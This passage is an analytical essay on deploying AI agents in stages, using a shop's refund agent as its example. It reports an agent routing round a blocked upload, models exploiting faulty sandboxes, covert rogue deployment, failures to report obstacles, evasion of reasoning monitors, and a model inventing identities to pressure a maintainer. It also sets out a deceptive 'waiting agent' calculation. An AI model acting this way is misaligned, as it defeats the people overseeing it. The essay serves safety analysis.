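According to THE Journal, Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, limits persistence by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the payment tool rejects a $35 refund, the refund agent should tell a clerk that it could not pay rather than look for another way to get the money to the customer. The customer then has to wait, and the shop needs someone to handle the failed cases. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

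### How well people approve an agent's actions

One protection is to have a person approve each step. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

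Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, so by that point the testers were hardly telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943. The testers would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they seem to have missed much the same commands as the classifier.

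The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did so well. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may use manual approval and auto mode for different kinds of work.

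Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 refunds proposed by the shop's agent are wrong. A clerk who notices 13.6% of them stops about three, and a tired clerk who notices 5% stops one. Clerks who know the refund rules may do much better than the testers, but the shop has to test this with planted errors.

People seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about preferences and not danger, but they suggest people read the plans. The shop could ask a clerk to approve only refunds above the cap, perhaps 25 a day, and leave the small ones to other protections.

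An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction. He lets Claude Code write all his code in auto mode, but when it reviews colleagues' proposed changes for him, he checks each review himself.

Experience also changes how people supervise. The February study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, they went from interrupting it in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Interrupting works well when a bad file edit can be undone, but it would come too late for an email the refund agent has already sent.

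### Undo and damage limits

Limits on damage don't depend on anyone's attention at the moment of the action. If the agent can pay out at most $1,000 a day, then

$$\text{greatest loss}=\$1{,}000\times\text{days until someone notices}.$$

If an audit finds the problem within a week, the shop loses at most $7,000. If the audit takes 81 days to find it, as long as the Philadelphia police waited to hear about the false tip, the loss could reach $81,000. The shop can halve its maximum loss by halving the cap or by checking twice as often.

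A 24-hour waiting period makes a refund fully reversible during that time, but the money comes back only if someone notices the error before the period ends. It doesn't help with a mistake that is discovered after 81 days.

An undo function may also cover less than people think. A programmer can restore a file saved in version control, but not the changes made since the last save. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks for unsaved work before it allows a command that could discard it. Before the agent starts, the shop should likewise try to reverse a real refund, a changed address and a wrong reply, to see which effects remain.

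Neither protection covers harm that isn't financial. If the agent tells an abusive former partner where a customer lives, the refund cap makes no difference and nobody can undo the message. Only the limit on reading helps, because an agent that can open just the logged-in customer's orders can't look up anyone else's address. But that limit fails if the former partner has the customer's password.

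*Sandboxing*, which means running the agent in an isolated environment, limits many kinds of damage at once. But someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability, and mistakes in the configuration matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's records of recent internal evaluations. The search found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandboxing software to reach something it was not supposed to. It did find several faulty configurations that models had made use of, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

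A refund agent can't work in complete isolation, because it has to reach the payment system and the customer. The shop can block its access to everything else, so that it can't open other websites or message anyone who hasn't written to the shop.

### Logs, and someone who can stop the agent

The log should contain the customer's message, every record the agent opened, every action it took and every action the software blocked. Blocked actions matter because an agent may respond by trying another way to do the same thing. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. If the log recorded only successful actions, a workaround like this that succeeded would look like an ordinary upload.

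At the shop, the equivalent would be a rejected refund followed by a voucher, a replacement order or a refund on another order for the same customer. Software can search for such pairs every night. A clerk should also compare the log with records that the agent doesn't write, such as complaints and the bank's list of payments.

A named person on every shift must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as by cancelling the key that lets it use the payment system. Some stops can be automatic. Anthropic describes a classifier that checks for models aggressively trying to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

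Claude Code's auto mode has a milder response, which is to go back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user has seen few prompts by then, so may be more alert than someone who has clicked through a hundred. But even the fresh testers in the experiment caught only about one dangerous command in six, so this fallback gives weak protection if the agent is doing something seriously wrong.

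If the shop stops the agent, its clerks have to take over. If a request takes a clerk six minutes, 500 requests take 50 hours, which is a full day's work for more than six people. A shop that has cut its staff to two clerks can answer about 160 requests on the day it stops the agent, and the other 340 customers have to wait. That will make the manager reluctant to stop it. The shop should keep enough clerks to handle the requests, or be able to bring some back quickly, for as long as it might need to switch the agent off.

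### When to lift the limits

The shop first has to decide what counts as a serious error. Here it means a refund that the rules forbid, or a message containing another customer's details. The agent's first work might then go through these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Requests checked | Error rate ruled out if all are clean | Most that wrong refunds can cost in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
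| 1 | Propose a decision that no customer sees | 300 | Above 1% | $0 |
| 2 | Reply, and refund up to $20 per order and $1,000 a day | 3,000 | Above 0.1% | $7,000 |
| 3 | Reply, and refund up to $50 per order and $5,000 a day | 3,000, chosen at random from 30,000 | Above 0.1% | $35,000 |

In stage 1, the clerk should decide each case before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the clerk can't approve it out of habit. Every disagreement goes to a second clerk. The shop could get through 300 requests in a day, but it should spread them over several weeks, because half of one day's messages may be about the same faulty kettle.

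These error rates assume that the person checking would notice an error. If clerks merely approve proposals and catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, 300 cases with no error found rule out only a rate above about 7%:

$$\frac{1-0.05^{1/300}}{0.136}\approx0.073.$$

The shop would need about 2,200 cases to rule out 1% with such clerks. Inattentive approval lets errors through, and it also makes the agent's record look clean enough to justify wider limits.

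Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm each error does. At 500 requests a day, it means up to one serious error every two days. If the error is a wrong refund of at most $50, the average loss is at most $25 a day, which is less than the cost of checking. If it is a leaked address, that rate is intolerable. To rule out a leak rate as high as one in 10,000, clerks would have to check 30,000 requests, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. It is better for the shop to restrict what the agent can read and have software search every outgoing message for other customers' details.

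A new version of the model resets the count, as the pump's updates do, and so does a new tool. The shop should therefore choose a fixed version of the model and decide for itself when to change it.

### Internal use, limited release and government access

Developers also release agents in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for customers on one plan, and Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, after internal tests and outside attacks on the system, it became the default for new sessions on several plans. Large companies still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

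During the outside tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared a set of successful synthetic attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it, partly with attacks it had withheld. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude is likely to do unprompted, so these rates don't predict how often auto mode fails in normal work.

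Making a feature the default is a larger step than it looks, because it also reaches people who have never thought about the feature. People who join a preview have chosen it and probably pay attention to what it does, so records from the preview are weaker evidence about people who never chose it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When a developer uses an agent internally first, it can see complete records, and its staff can report problems directly. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Together, these changes suggest that the agent needed less help, although the drop in interventions alone could have meant that people had stopped watching. Internal use is not automatically contained,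 however. An employee's agent can reach the same public websites as a customer's, and the October report covers internal use as well as evaluations.

The US government has begun to add its own stage to the release of AI models. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

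Early access lets officials look for dangers that a model brings to any deployment, such as skill at breaking into computers. They can't observe the model working with the refund shop's rules and customers, so the shop still needs its own first stage. Thirty days is also a short time to find harm that nobody notices at once. If an agent sent a false tip on the first day of such a review, and the tip took as long to come to light as the one in Philadelphia, the model could already have been on sale for seven weeks.

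## Whether experience with weaker agents can vouch for stronger ones

The shop resets its count when it switches to a new version of the model. But if the old version answered 30,000 requests without leaking an address, the manager will probably expect much the same of the new one. Every method of gradual widening depends on a similar inference. The cart's team accepts an untried speed because a nearby speed was safe and a Lipschitz bound, $L$, limits how much worse the new speed can be. For AI agents, the old model corresponds to the tested speed, the new model corresponds to the untried one, and the distance between them is how much more the new model can do. This reasoning works only if some finite $L$ exists, so that a limited gain in ability can bring only a limited increase in harm. If harm can jump, and the first large harm is irreversible, no record of weaker agents, however long,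 can justify the next step.

### The attempt that has to succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that there is such a jump. While a system is weak, people can notice a failure, switch the system off and try again. Once a system could overpower them, they may not get a second try, so the first system that strong has to be safe. Yudkowsky allows that researchers might solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that they won't have them.

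In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the move from weaker to stronger agents with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but conditions there differ from those in space, and they can't retrieve the probe for repairs after launch.

A probe at least doesn't behave well on purpose while engineers are testing it. Suppose an agent has a goal that its developers didn't intend. If it acts on that goal and succeeds, it gains $G$. If it fails, it loses $C$, because the developers retrain it or shut it down. With a chance $p$ of success, acting is worthwhile only if

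$$pG>(1-p)\,C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If $C$ is nine times $G$, the agent waits until its chance of success is above 90%. Successive models with chances of 5%, 40% and 85% would all behave perfectly, but the next one, at 92%, would misbehave, and no finite $L$ allows for such a jump.

A longer record doesn't help either. Say the team thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is waiting in this way. An honest agent and a waiting one would both complete a million tasks properly, so the chance would still be 10% afterwards. Bishop and colleagues could use failure-free periods to reduce a doubt of that size only because they assumed a constant failure rate.

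This argument assumes an agent that has a lasting goal of its own, can tell roughly when it would win, and can hold back until then. People who favour gradual deployment mostly dispute that all three traits could appear together without anyone noticing.

### The case for learning on the way up

OpenAI follows a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. It releases each system while its abilities are still limited, learns from how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now looks weak, for almost nine months. It explained in March 2025 that it had then imagined human-level AI arriving in a single leap, which developers could only practice for by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how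 to make the next one safe. OpenAI also said in 2023 that the balance of benefit and harm could shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its deployment plans.

Paul Christiano, who led early research at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning beforehand. He also accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he rejects the further claim that people can learn nothing useful before it. Researchers can build small versions of the failures they fear and find out which methods catch them. In his view, the lack of retries mostly makes the problem harder for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve it before going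 ahead.

Yudkowsky replies that lessons from experiments often come too late. Researchers used to build neural networks with sigmoids, functions that flatten out at both ends and so weaken the signal a deep network learns from. They took decades to discover and popularize the simple replacement, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. He expects the first critical attempt to rely on methods as immature as sigmoids were. This is a good argument against assuming that some learning is enough, but it doesn't show how much is needed, and neither side knows how to calculate that.

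Christiano's side has a good answer to the problem of the waiting agent, which is that such an agent also has to get things right without practice. If it misjudges its chances once in every 1,000 convincing opportunities, acts too early and fails, a team that gives it 3,000 such opportunities has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But if the team then trains the agent until the attempts stop, the training may have removed the goal or merely improved the agent's judgement of when to act, and the team can't tell which from another 3,000 clean trials.

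In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason for confidence. They argue that how fast AI changes the world will depend more on people and organizations than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. If they are right, even a sudden gain in ability would reach hospitals and banks slowly, leaving time to notice small failures.

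That delay is shortest inside the companies that build the models, where staff can put a new model to work at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. A rogue deployment this small, if someone discovers it, is the kind of early failure that gradual deployment depends on. But the finding shows that slow adoption by hospitals does not protect against a failure at the developer.

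### Four assumptions and the current models

The formal results in the earlier sections assume that similar situations have similar outcomes and that someone observes the harm. Most also assume that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is judging it, and that small mistakes come before large ones.

The first of these holds fairly well between neighbouring models, with exceptions that are hard to predict. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Despite the similar overall scores, a business that relied on the old model to report such obstacles would have been worse off with either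 new one.

The rule also requires a measure of how far apart two models are. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Without a good estimate of the distance between models, a team couldn't tell a small step from a large one, even if it knew $L$.

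If a model can't break into a network, a weaker model almost certainly can't either, but a stronger one might. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability therefore has to be made again for each more capable model, and it can be weak even for the original model. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

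The evidence on whether people observe the harm is worse, as shown by the false tip in Philadelphia and by a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, spent three weeks testing that system and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production system, but METR has not verified this.

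The assumption that judging an agent doesn't change how it behaves is already false to some degree. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than an older model did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good test results from a newer model are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same results from an older one, though neither finding shows an agent behaving well while it waits for a chance to misbehave.

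So far, small mistakes have come before large ones. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Developers can learn a good deal from such a case, but it can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect visible failures from agents too weak or clumsy to win. Both also expect visible failures to become rarer, either because developers are fixing the models or because the models are getting better at choosing when to act.

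More tasks won't settle it either, since the independent trials here are changes of model. Suppose a developer has replaced its model ten times, and each time the old record correctly predicted how the new model would behave. The 95% upper limit on the chance that the prediction fails at the next change is

$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 26\%.$$

Even this figure assumes that the next change is like the previous ten, which Yudkowsky denies. A developer can collect this evidence only by writing down its predictions before each release. Experiments in which researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and a separate team tries to find it are more informative about a waiting agent, because the researchers already know what the goal is.

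### When the next model arrives before the evidence

Suppose a developer releases a clearly better model every six months and needs four months to take each one through its stages. That leaves two months to apply the lessons to the next model. If progress becomes twice as fast, an equally large improvement arrives after three months, a month before the evidence about the last model is complete. The developer must then rely on evidence about the model before that, which is two steps behind the new one. If this continues, every model starts without useful evidence from earlier models.

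For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen staff and had access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

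Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between what AI can do on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Even at that factor, the developer with the six-month cycle would have its next model after 4.3 months, leaving it little more than a week to apply the lessons.

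In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling implies for the research itself. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Compute has not grown faster than before, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, with great uncertainty, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

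Faster research doesn't shorten the wait for harm to appear. If AI lets researchers do ten days' work in one, they can do more than two years' work in the 81 days that passed before the police heard about the false tip.

Warning thresholds can also lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said that it met its threshold for dramatic acceleration only in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones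 in turn.) Greenblatt's forecast, based on experience with earlier models, was too low.

### A compulsory wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow this loop by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it unworkable, fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and believes that developers can build AI safely.

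Anthropic has adopted a wait of its own, but it lasts only 14 days. If every model has to help build its successor, a wait of $w$ days allows at most $365/w$ rounds of self-improvement a year:

| Wait | Most rounds in a year | Length of a round with 20 days of other work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 34 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 80 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 110 days |

These limits hardly matter while training a new model takes months, but they would become very important if AI cut the rest of the cycle to a few weeks, the case Amodei worries about.

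The wait looks weaker as a way to gather evidence. Of the three periods, only 90 days would have been long enough for the false tip to come to light. The wait also restricts only research on future models, so it produces evidence about the new model only if someone uses that model for other work, within limits, and monitors it. Unlike a stage, which lasts until the results are good enough, the wait ends on a set date.

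The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that he calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. A company that waits alone can lose much of its lead, since by Amodei's account the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is an argument for a law that binds all of them. Such a law would have to define AI-driven self-improvement, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what counts. For example, the definition would need to settle whether a developer breaks the rule if its new model fixes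 a fault in the software that will train its successor.

Other critics think the plan doesn't go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei has to assume that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticized an earlier Amodei proposal to start with transparency laws and use what they revealed to write stricter ones. It argued that governments would not have time to gather the evidence if powerful AI was one or two years away, as Amodei estimated. The November plan answers part of this criticism by asking for binding rules now, but Congress still has to pass them.

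Waiting has some support among people who disagree about where AI is heading. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agree in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that alignment remains unsolved, that safety therefore can't rest on training alone, and that governments should prevent unmonitored self-improvement.

Anthropic has also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work was useful, even if those issues reveal little about how the next model will behave. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) had objected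 to letting the industry police itself, especially through the head of the leading company.
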